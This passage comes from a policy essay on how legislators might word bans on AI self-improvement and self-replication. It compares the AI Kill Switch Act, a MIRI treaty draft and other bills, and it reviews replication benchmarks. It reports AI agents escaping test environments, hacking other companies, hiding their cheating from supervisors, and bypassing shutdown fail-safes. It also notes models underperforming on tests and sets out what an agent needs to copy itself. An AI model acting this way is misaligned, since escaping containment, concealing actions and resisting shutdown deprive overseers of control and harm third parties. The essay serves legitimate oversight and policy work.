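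A legislature could fine that company regardless of fault, as some laws do for pollution. Making it an offence to keep operating the system after learning what it did would be fairer and probably easier to defend in court. The company may not have known beforehand what the system would do, but it couldn't claim ignorance after learning of the event. The prosecution would also have a mental element it could prove, which is otherwise very difficult when nobody intended the act.

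Responsibility is less clear when several organisations are involved. According to MeriTalk (2026), Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had got onto the internet from other organisations' evaluation environments in three incidents. A clause that binds only "the developer" would not cover an evaluator that set up the environment badly, and one that binds only "the operator" might not cover Anthropic.

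### The AI Kill Switch Act

A law can also respond to what a system does without making that behaviour an offence. Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. Companies would have to build and maintain the means of shutting their systems down, and would carry out the orders themselves. The government would not have a switch of its own, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

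Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary may give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term means any of four things, if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave):

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
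- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill gives four examples of the last: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

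Neither self-improvement nor self-replication is on the list. Access to the weights comes closest to replication, since a system needs its weights to make a complete copy of itself. Altering safety restrictions overlaps with the part of Khanna's ban about containment and shutdown controls. But a model that helped build a far more capable successor at its developer's request would not trigger anything on the list.

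Whether a failed attempt counts depends on the verb. A system can "pursue" a goal without reaching it, so an unsuccessful attempt at an unintended goal may count. "Attaining" access to the weights requires success. "Interference" with a shutdown instruction could be read to include or exclude cases where the system shut down in the end. A drafter who wants attempts to count should say so and name a visible step, such as sending weights to an outside machine. An attempt normally requires a purpose, and it is unclear how anyone would prove that a model had one.

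A company breaks the law if it fails to report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it or disobeys an order, but not merely because the incident happened. Once it receives an order, it must act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force during the reconsideration. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company at the $500 million revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Most other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

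An order of this kind is quicker than a prosecution because the secretary doesn't have to prove fault. That makes loose triggers more tolerable than in a criminal statute, though a mistaken shutdown could still hurt many customers. But the power does little to deter a company from building the system, and it doesn't authorize the secretary to stop a second company from building a similar one.

The bill's supporters describe it more broadly than its text allows. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which describes a capability. One endorsement in the release refers to a system that "poses a credible risk". Under the bill's text, the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures, and credible risk matters only for those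 measures. The emergency order requires an incident that "has occurred".

Anthropic's draft bill is based on risk instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in*, an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report a danger of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model's release. The government could therefore act before any event, but only after a court hearing. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary has to wait for the event but can then act before any court is involved.

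### Trying the wording on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that over a thousand agents were involved and that they were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later admitted that its system had also accessed four other services. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in three incidents. Meta disclosed one incident, in which a misconfigured test gave a model internet access and the model hacked another company.

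All of these acts were serious, but the reports do not describe any of the models copying itself to another machine or building a successor. Running a thousand agents is not self-replication if they all depend on the developer's servers. A ban limited to self-improvement and self-replication, however well worded, would probably not have covered the incidents that did most to interest Congress in a ban.

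| Incident | Replication or self-improvement | Khanna's ban, read as behaviour-based | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | None reported | Only if escaping containment counts as changing it | Concealment fits, but the testing exclusion probably applies |
| Anthropic's three breaches | None reported | Doubtful, for the same reason | Testing exclusion probably applies |
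| Meta's breach | None reported | Probably not, since the test setup supplied the internet access | Testing exclusion probably applies |
| OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch | None reported | Probably, as a change to shutdown controls | Yes, if it happened outside testing |

The last row refers to an agent that, according to the same Tom's Hardware article, bypassed several fail-safes until people stopped it manually. This case fits both bills best, but "change" is still an awkward verb for it, because a system can bypass a control without changing it. "Disables, alters or bypasses" would cover all of these cases except perhaps Meta's.

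The agents at Hugging Face also show that loss of control is hard to define by goals. They were trying to complete their assignment, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI intended the goal and objected only to the means. Khanna's clause on "core objectives" is open to the same argument. Concealment is a safer trigger, because the agents' messages to one another are evidence of it.

But none of this may matter under the Kill Switch Act, because the agents were taking part in a test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power, but Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face incident. Timing may explain the mismatch, because the text on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill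 switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) dates the disclosure to the Tuesday of the following week, two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

The secretary's one reasonable argument would be that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's live systems weren't one. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the exercise was still running. A court could accept either argument.

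The sponsors had good reason to exclude tests, because otherwise a researcher would create a reportable incident every time they provoked bad behaviour in order to study it. Such tests are useful. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a supporter quoted in Lieu's release, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. But the exclusion depends on why the system was running, when it should depend on where the effects occurred. It could cover "an occurrence whose effects remain within a controlled test environment". This wording would exempt the Fudan trials but count the attack on Hugging Face from the moment it reached someone else's computers.

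### A dated event, and what it costs to wait for one

The incidents show why a drafter might prefer behaviour-based wording. OpenAI's agents broke into another company on particular days, and the victim can confirm it, so nobody has to argue about whether they were able to. A judge can follow that evidence more easily than a dispute over what a model might do with better tools. Behaviour-based wording also does not cover a model that has some worrying ability but never uses it, which matters if, as critics of the Sanders and Casar bill argue, a capability-based ban would cover much of what is already on sale.

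The obvious drawback of this wording is that the first event may be one that nobody can undo, such as a working copy on a machine that the developer can't find. Under the "one-bite rule" in some US states, an owner is liable for a dog bite only if they had reason to know that the dog was dangerous, which in practice often means that it had bitten before. Waiting for a first event is more tolerable with dogs because one bite is rarely catastrophic.

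### The incentive not to look

Behaviour-based wording also gives developers a reason not to look, because the ban applies only once somebody has seen the behaviour. Suppose a model copies itself, unprompted, in one run out of 200. A developer that watches 1,000 independent runs has a better than 99% chance of seeing this at least once, while one that watches ten has about a 5% chance. If one sighting makes the model illegal, the developer that ran more tests will almost certainly lose its model, while the other will probably keep an identical model on the market.

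A company can limit the evidence of what its systems do by running shorter tests, giving agents fewer tools during testing, or deleting logs after a week. Khanna's penalties for disabling logging would stop staff from switching off an existing logging system, but wouldn't by themselves require the company to build a good one. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting period starts when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, so a company that monitors poorly may never have to report anything.

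Some evidence suggests that companies are slow to disclose even the problems they know about. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* reports that OpenAI was slow to disclose breaches and notify the people affected, including after its agents hacked an Australian government healthcare website. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet critical of the industry, and the article gives no reason for the delay. Still, a ban would give companies a much stronger reason to stay silent than they had in 2026, when disclosure risked embarrassment and lawsuits but not the loss of the model.

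The usual reply is to make testing and reporting compulsory, and several politicians have proposed parts of this:

- Khanna would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to the agency.
- Moran has a separate bill on incident reporting, according to Politico.
- Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.
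- Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wants mandatory reporting of safety breaches and protection for whistleblowers.

The monitoring bill from Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would have federal evaluators test directly, before a model is deployed, whether it can do AI research by itself. But according to Whitesides's office, the power to request companies' figures would come from testing agreements between government and industry. If companies can decline to sign, the bill doesn't remove their incentive not to look for what their models can do, because those with the most to hide are the least likely to sign.

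Giving outside auditors permanent access is better than relying on companies to report, because a company can avoid detecting a behaviour by not looking for it. Common Dreams reported that Amodei's outline for legislation includes evaluators with "employee-like access". Lenient treatment for companies that report themselves would also help. US aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and the Kill Switch Act makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines. A ban could go further by imposing its heaviest penalty for hiding an event and a much lighter penalty, or none, for the event itself.

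Compulsory testing creates a problem for a ban worded around behaviour to avoid arguments about abilities. If a required test makes a model copy itself, the law has to treat that either as something the model has done or as evidence of what it can do. If the result triggers the ban, the ban becomes capability-based, with tests as its measure, and developers will again want the tests to be easy. If the result triggers nothing, the government has collected information it can't act on. A workable compromise is for events inside a test to trigger duties, such as reporting the result and strengthening the controls before any further use, and for the ban itself to cover only events whose effects reach the outside world.

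## Wording a ban on what developers do

A ban on developer activities can apply before the dangerous model exists, which is why MIRI's draft agreement takes this form. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand, so they limit the activities that produce such systems.

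A ban on what developers do is hard to word because a developer does thousands of things while building a new model, and other software companies do most of them too. A drafter has to decide whose conduct the ban covers, which uses of AI it forbids, which later models those uses must involve, at what scale they are forbidden, and how much human direction makes them acceptable.

### Banning the research or the use of AI in it

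The MIRI draft is a treaty between states, led by the United States and China. Each state would enforce the treaty's limits on everyone within its borders. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Computing used in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
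| More than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The top limit is slightly below the amount of computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total, would take a week to reach the monitoring level and about two years to reach the top limit.

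These limits apply regardless of who wrote the training code, so an oversized run is unlawful even if people did all the work by hand. AI may lawfully write all the code for an approved run, provided the code uses only techniques on an official list.

Limits on computing weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. A technical body would class each kind of restricted research as "Controlled", which states must monitor, or "Banned", which nobody may do.

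Article VIII forbids the research itself, whether people or AI systems do it. A mathematician who worked out a much cheaper training method on paper would be doing restricted research, while a company whose AI agents ran a drug-discovery project from start to finish would not. Neither this article nor the one on training forbids using AI in research as such.

One likely reason is that such a rule would be hard to enforce. In their notes on monitoring chips, Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this gap was tolerable because existing systems did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement looks less reliable now that AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory. They also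 warn that once an AI can automate much of AI development, controls will have to cover running models as well as training them.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is that no AI should improve another AI. The plan applies this condition only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. Without that limit, the condition, taken literally, would cover any program that helps to train a model, including the compilers that turn programmers' code into instructions for a chip.

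The definition excludes compilers and test scripts, but it still covers nearly every useful AI model, including ChatGPT, because training is a form of mathematical optimisation. One early critic argued that the condition would be too unpopular to implement, that softening it would make it too weak to be useful, and that it added little to the plan's other conditions. The definition specifies which tools the rule covers, but most of the disagreement is about which uses of them it should forbid.

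A drafter who fears superintelligence, however it is built, has good reason to ban the research, since people could build it without help from AI. If the drafter fears only that AI will speed up research until people can no longer follow it, a ban on the research stops far more than necessary, and the clause should address the use of AI in research.

### Developer, use, successor and scale

Developers can easily avoid a clause that binds only "developers" by having a contractor run the experiments. To prevent this, the MIRI draft bars states from assisting banned research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

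A domestic statute could borrow most of the list, but banning "teaching" and "publishing" would raise free-speech problems in the United States. The US government has treated some privately created nuclear information as secret since 1946, and Scher and colleagues note that whether this is constitutional is still unsettled. A ban on running AI systems for a given purpose would probably be easier to defend, because people could still write about the research.

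The draft also treats unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Governments can agree to that among themselves, but a law generally can't require a US criminal court to presume what a defendant intended. A statute would do better to make the prohibited use an offence if the developer knew what the AI was doing, without requiring proof that they wanted to build something dangerous.

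Describing the use is harder because AI can write training code, generate training data, propose experiments, run them, or grade another model's answers. A general phrase such as "facilitate research" covers all of these, but also a chatbot that explains an error message. A clearer ban would list specific uses, which might include choosing the training method, choosing which experiments to run, and deciding which results to adopt, because these determine what the next model will be like. Generating training data is a difficult case because developers routinely use AI for it, but a model can pass on its abilities through that data without changing any code.

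The ban should describe the successor in terms that a developer can apply before training. A developer can't apply "more capable" at that point, so it is better to cover any training run above a stated size. The clause should also say "any AI system", not "the system's own successor". Otherwise two companies could avoid the ban by using each other's models for research, because neither model would be working on its own successor.

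Scale can mean the size of the project or the share of it that AI does. A size limit is useful for deciding who has to comply, because it exempts students and small firms, and developers can calculate in advance whether it applies to them. It does not show whether people still direct the research, so the clause also needs a test of human direction.

### How much of the work AI does

A ban that began when AI did "most of the work" would have applied to Anthropic by its count of merged code, but not by its estimate of how much research AI led. Anthropic reported in an essay that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. (The Decoder's article about the essay, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, has a higher figure in its headline.) In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated the share of its AI research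 and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

The 26% figure comes from a scale of automation levels. "Leads" is level 4, at which Claude leads the work and people supervise it. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. In the table below, only the "leads" step comes from Anthropic, and the others illustrate where else a legislature could draw the line.

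| Role of AI in the research | What a ban starting at this step would cover |
|---|---|
| Answers researchers' questions | Nearly every AI developer, and many students |
| Writes code that people specify and review | Most companies that use coding agents to build AI |
| Completes whole tasks that people choose and check | Laboratories that hand over experiments but keep control of the research plan |
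| Leads the work under human supervision | About a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 |
| Does everything without supervision | Only fully autonomous research, which Anthropic said in June it had not reached |

The steps are harder to tell apart in real research than in a table. A prosecutor could argue that the agents in Anthropic's safety project led the work because they designed every experiment, and the company could answer that the agents completed a task somebody had set.

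A ban only on fully autonomous research would be the clearest and would disturb the fewest companies, but it might take effect too late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. In one of Anthropic's own scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, people still direct the research while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. A ban on research "without human direction" would never apply in that scenario, however fast the research went.

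Setting the ban at the second step would cover that company along with everyone else who uses a coding agent to build AI. That leaves the steps in between, which need more precise wording. "Leads" is too vague for a criminal statute, but a legislature could replace it with questions with factual answers: who chose the research question, who approved the experiments, and who decided to adopt the result in a large training run. If an AI system did all three, the developer has handed over the research, even if a person watched.

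A requirement for human review might also slow research down directly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If ten engineers can each carefully read 500 lines an hour for six hours a day, they can approve 30,000 lines a day. If the AI writes 300,000 lines a day, 270,000 have to wait. A company in this position would have a strong reason to approve code without reading it, so the statute would have to define a review by what the reviewer examined, not just by a signature.

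Percentages make poor thresholds even when a company reports them honestly. Code is easy to count, but a thousand lines of routine tests matter less than one line that changes how a model learns. Staff surveys can take importance into account, but METR's review cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from them. If crossing 25% made the work illegal, companies would soon find reasons to classify borderline projects as human-led. Even with a sound measure, a regulator would have to establish whether the developer's own records were good enough as evidence.

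### Casar's "skinny bill"

Reason reported that Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X in early November 2026. A day earlier, METR had published an estimate that the rate of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, and had attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican support. He does not appear to have published a text since. He pointed to S. 5493 to explain the idea, so the narrower bill might be capability-based. However, METR measured the effect of a developer's activity, and that effect seems to have prompted the post.

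His spoken description allows either a complete ban or a limit on the speed or extent of automated research. He said that until people have better control of the situation, "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated". Because the restriction would last only until then, the bill also needs a condition for ending it, such as a regulator's finding that specified controls work.

A short bill puts more weight on its definitions, because it has no new department to clarify them later. An activity-based version could avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and still be brief:

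> "No person shall begin a training run above [a stated size] using a training method that an AI system selected, unless a named employee reviewed the evidence for that method and approved its use."

This wording would permit AI to write code, run experiments and suggest methods, but would forbid a company from letting AI decide how to train the next large model with nobody checking. It would do little to slow AI development, since one diligent employee could approve the results of a lot of automated work. Supporters who want to slow it significantly would also need to limit how often a company may train such models, or how much research AI may do between approvals.

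The alternative is to leave the decision to companies, which describe the risk in similar terms. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but would decide for itself when a risk was bad enough to slow or stop development.

### Measuring the activity without banning it

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides and Harrigan introduced in August 2026, would give legislators some of the information they lack. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, lists it as H.R. 10180. According to Rep. George Whitesides's office, the sponsors present it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

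The bill works through the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests models before release. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST's director may not sign such an agreement with a frontier developer unless it requires the developer to disclose, on request, how far AI was used to "facilitate or conduct" research on the model or its development. The director could ask for:

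- any measure of this that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how far AI did the work without human review
- the method behind the estimate

The bill contains no prohibited level of automation and no penalties.

"Facilitate" would be dangerous in a criminal ban, but it does little harm in a reporting requirement, because a company that reports too much has only wasted some time. The weakness is that different companies' figures may not be comparable. One might report lines of code, another the hours that agents ran, and a third, which keeps no measure of its own, only an estimate from its managers. The description of the method would help NIST interpret each figure, but it would not put them on the same scale. If Congress means to base a later ban on these figures, it should have NIST prescribe at least one measure that every company reports.

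Measurement has some support within the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's policy blueprint from June, which proposed that NIST's AI centre measure recursive self-improvement. The blueprint would also override state AI laws, so the developer was not offering measurement as a step towards a ban.

### Ordinary coding help and evasion

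The most common practical objection to an activity-based ban is that it would make ordinary programming illegal. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of public code changes on the hosting site GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week. Most of that code presumably has nothing to do with training AI. But an engineer at a frontier laboratory may use the same agent to fix both the company website and the training software.

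The objection is decisive against a clause that forbids any AI "assistance" with a later model, but much weaker against one that applies only above a high computing threshold and only to decisions about how to train. Such a clause would not cover the website or most work on the training software. Some borderline cases would remain, such as when an agent fixes a fault and thereby changes what the model learns, but a regulator could address these through guidance.

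Relabelling is harder to prevent. A laboratory could call its automated research "infrastructure", and the label would often be true, because software that cuts training costs by 20% also frees money for a larger model. The MIRI draft leaves room for some of this by exempting research on specific applications, with "scientific discovery" among its examples. AI research is itself a science, and a coding assistant is a specific application, the most useful one for building AI. The draft does withhold the exemption from work that advances general cognitive capabilities, which helps, but someone must first judge whether the work advances them.

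Whether the clause applies should depend on how the developer uses the work. If the output of automated research goes into a large training run, the clause applies, whichever department produced it and whatever the project was called. Safety research needs an exception, but one that ends when the developer uses the results to make a more capable model.

Some improvements involve no training. An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding can become considerably better at research while its weights stay the same. The restriction in the MIRI draft covers improvements to "methods for training", but its notes say the ban would also need to cover advances in the algorithms that run trained models. A drafter who wants the wider rule should put it in the article, since a court may give the notes less weight.

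Developers can also split the work into pieces that each fall below the threshold for regulation. Article IV of the MIRI draft limits each training run separately and has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could give an existing model twelve rounds of further training, each using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Each round would be too small to need approval, but together they would exceed the 10²³ limit. Inspectors might notice, because the draft would place every cluster larger than 16 H100s under continuous monitoring. Still, it would be simpler to add up all the training that a model and its earlier versions receive.

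US banking law addresses the same problem. Banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and dividing a deposit to avoid the report is a separate crime. An AI ban could include a similar offence for dividing research or training among projects, companies or countries to stay below a limit. People would still try it, as they do with bank deposits. But they would need the cooperation of many colleagues, any of whom could report it, and the request to divide the work would be evidence of their intent.

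### Giving an agent the means to copy itself

To prevent self-replication, a ban should forbid developers from giving an AI agent what it needs to launch copies of itself unsupervised. The agent needs its model's weights, computing power to run them, and credentials (the passwords or digital keys that let a program use an account). Removing any one of these would have stopped the systems in the Fudan trials.

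Each of them is ordinary by itself. Backup software copies weights, and engineers routinely give agents the credentials for rented servers. The clause should therefore apply to the combination:

> "No person shall give an AI agent access to its own model weights together with the credentials and computing power to start another copy, unless a person must approve each copy before it starts."

An inspector could check this from the permission settings before any copy existed. The wording also does not ban the common software that starts extra copies of a model when more customers arrive, provided the agent has no control over that software. It would cover a user who tells an agent to spread across rented servers, because it binds any person, not only developers. Researchers who repeat the Fudan experiment would need an exception for machines with no outside connection.

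If a model's weights are public, an agent running on it may be able to download them from the internet without anyone giving them to it. With internet access and a company payment card, the agent may already have everything else it needs to replicate itself. The practical controls are then on spending and on starting new servers. Replacing "give an AI agent access to" with "allow an AI agent to obtain" would make the operator responsible for those controls.

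The word "give" also doesn't cover cases where an agent takes something. An agent may find a key that a careless engineer left in a shared file, or break into a server, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A separate duty to secure weights and credentials, with penalties for recklessness, would cover some of these cases, but an agent could still break out of a careful company without the company committing any offence.

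### If AI has reasons not to improve itself

Most arguments for banning self-improvement assume that a capable AI would pursue it, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many systems would have good reason to avoid it. An AI that builds a more powerful successor faces the same danger as people who build AI, because the successor may have different goals and get rid of its maker to achieve them. Salib's references to an AI's reasons and fears can be read as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

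Giving the successor the same goal does not necessarily protect the original AI. Suppose an AI gets credit for each paper clip it makes and copies this goal into a stronger system. The new system gets credit only for its own paper clips, so it has an incentive to take the older system's resources. The argument is weaker for plain self-replication, since an exact copy would compete for resources but be no stronger than the original.

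Whether a system avoids self-improvement depends on which abilities it acquires first. Salib expects a system to refrain from improving itself if it can recognise the danger before it can reliably pass its goals on to a successor. A system that can improve itself before it can recognise the danger might do so, though he thinks abilities are less likely to arrive in that order. He also argues that AI systems might cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people do.

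If Salib is right, a ban on models that improve themselves "on their own" targets the less likely route, and developers become a more important target. A company may want a better model whether or not the current one has any reason to help. Salib also notes that people could build dangerous superintelligence without help from AI, and that competition may be why they keep improving AI despite the risks. A law that bound every developer would reduce that pressure, since no company would lose ground to a rival by complying.

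Salib's argument is much less reassuring about AI that works under instruction. A model can improve training code at an engineer's request without weighing its own survival at all. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes doesn't refute the argument, because Anthropic's staff wanted the work done, but it shows that AI can contribute a great deal to its successors without setting out to improve itself. A ban on developers' activities should therefore apply whether the AI started the work or a person requested it.

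## Abilities that tests have not brought out

A test score shows what a model did with the help its testers gave it. Someone with more time or better tools can often get better results from the same model, so a score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do. A ban on systems "capable of" copying or improving themselves therefore has to specify how much unsuccessful effort is enough for the law to treat a system as incapable.

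### The elicitation budget

An elicitation budget is everything a tester may use to get a model to succeed, including prompts, tools, scaffolding, computing power, repeated attempts, expert time and further training. It makes sense to define capability relative to this budget. For a given task, let C(B) be the highest success rate that anyone could get from the model with budget B. A tester who tries ten set-ups learns the success rate of the best one. That measured rate can exceed C(B) only through luck in a small sample or because answers leaked into the training data. C(B) never falls as B grows, because a tester with a larger budget can leave some of it unused.

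A legal threshold means little until the legislature fixes how much elicitation, or effort to bring out a model's abilities, the test must use. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. A ban that applied at 50% would cover the model only under the second test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration", and finds that most published claims omit it.

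### What scaffolding, computing power and training add

Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web searches and file reading. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points if runs that crashed because of a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if they count as wrong answers. One scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only about six points.

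Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The opposite happened with Anthropic's models on the harder tasks, where the most capable one gained the most from scaffolding. A regulator therefore can't assume that the gap between tested and actual ability will close as models improve. No single scaffold was best for every model, so a legal test should use several and count the highest score.

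The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. The gain has since shrunk, though AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference. In the past, even the strongest new model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. An older model that passed its test may therefore be more of a concern, with good software built around it, than a newer model that failed.

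Computing power during use has an uneven effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
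| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in the last two rows are small partly because the limits were already generous. On a set of hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows where their scores would level off. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so a budget fixed by statute today would probably understate the abilities of later models by a growing margin.

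Feedback also helped on some benchmarks. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 points without feedback. An agent trying to copy itself can get this kind of feedback on its own, by sending the copy a message and seeing whether it answers.

The evidence on further training is thinner, at least for the abilities that a ban would cover. AISI found that small open models trained to persuade could rival much larger ones at persuasion, and that this training added more than an increase in size did. But AISI often can't fine-tune the companies' models, and it acknowledges that it may underestimate their full abilities. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their ability, which would make test scores understate what they can do even further.

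### Tests of self-replication

The Fudan team published its first replication experiment in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). The team told two systems to replicate themselves on the machine they were already using, and defined success essentially as it later did in 2025. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten runs, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. One failed run ended when the agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a software conflict.

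In their 2025 study of 32 systems, Pan and colleagues moved the copying to a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves like a second computer. They put the login details in the prompt, and a simplified login service then allocated a container with a suitable graphics processor (GPU). They left some necessary software off the installation list so that the systems would have to detect the omissions. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes. The two best systems succeeded in seven runs out of ten, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

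RepliBench, a benchmark that AISI introduced in 2025, instead splits replication into tasks, such as passing a bank-style identity check or buying computing power from a cloud provider, and scores each one separately. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

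AISI's later figures are average success rates over ten attempts on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by the summer of 2025 two models scored above 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

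*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding test so far, which combines the stages. Each agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its agent software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Test | What the system had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
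| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Start a copy on the same machine | 9 of 10 runs (Qwen2.5-72B), 5 of 10 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Start a copy in a prepared container, with login details supplied | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once in 10 runs |
| AISI, summer 2025 | Complete separate, simplified tasks | Over 60% for two models |
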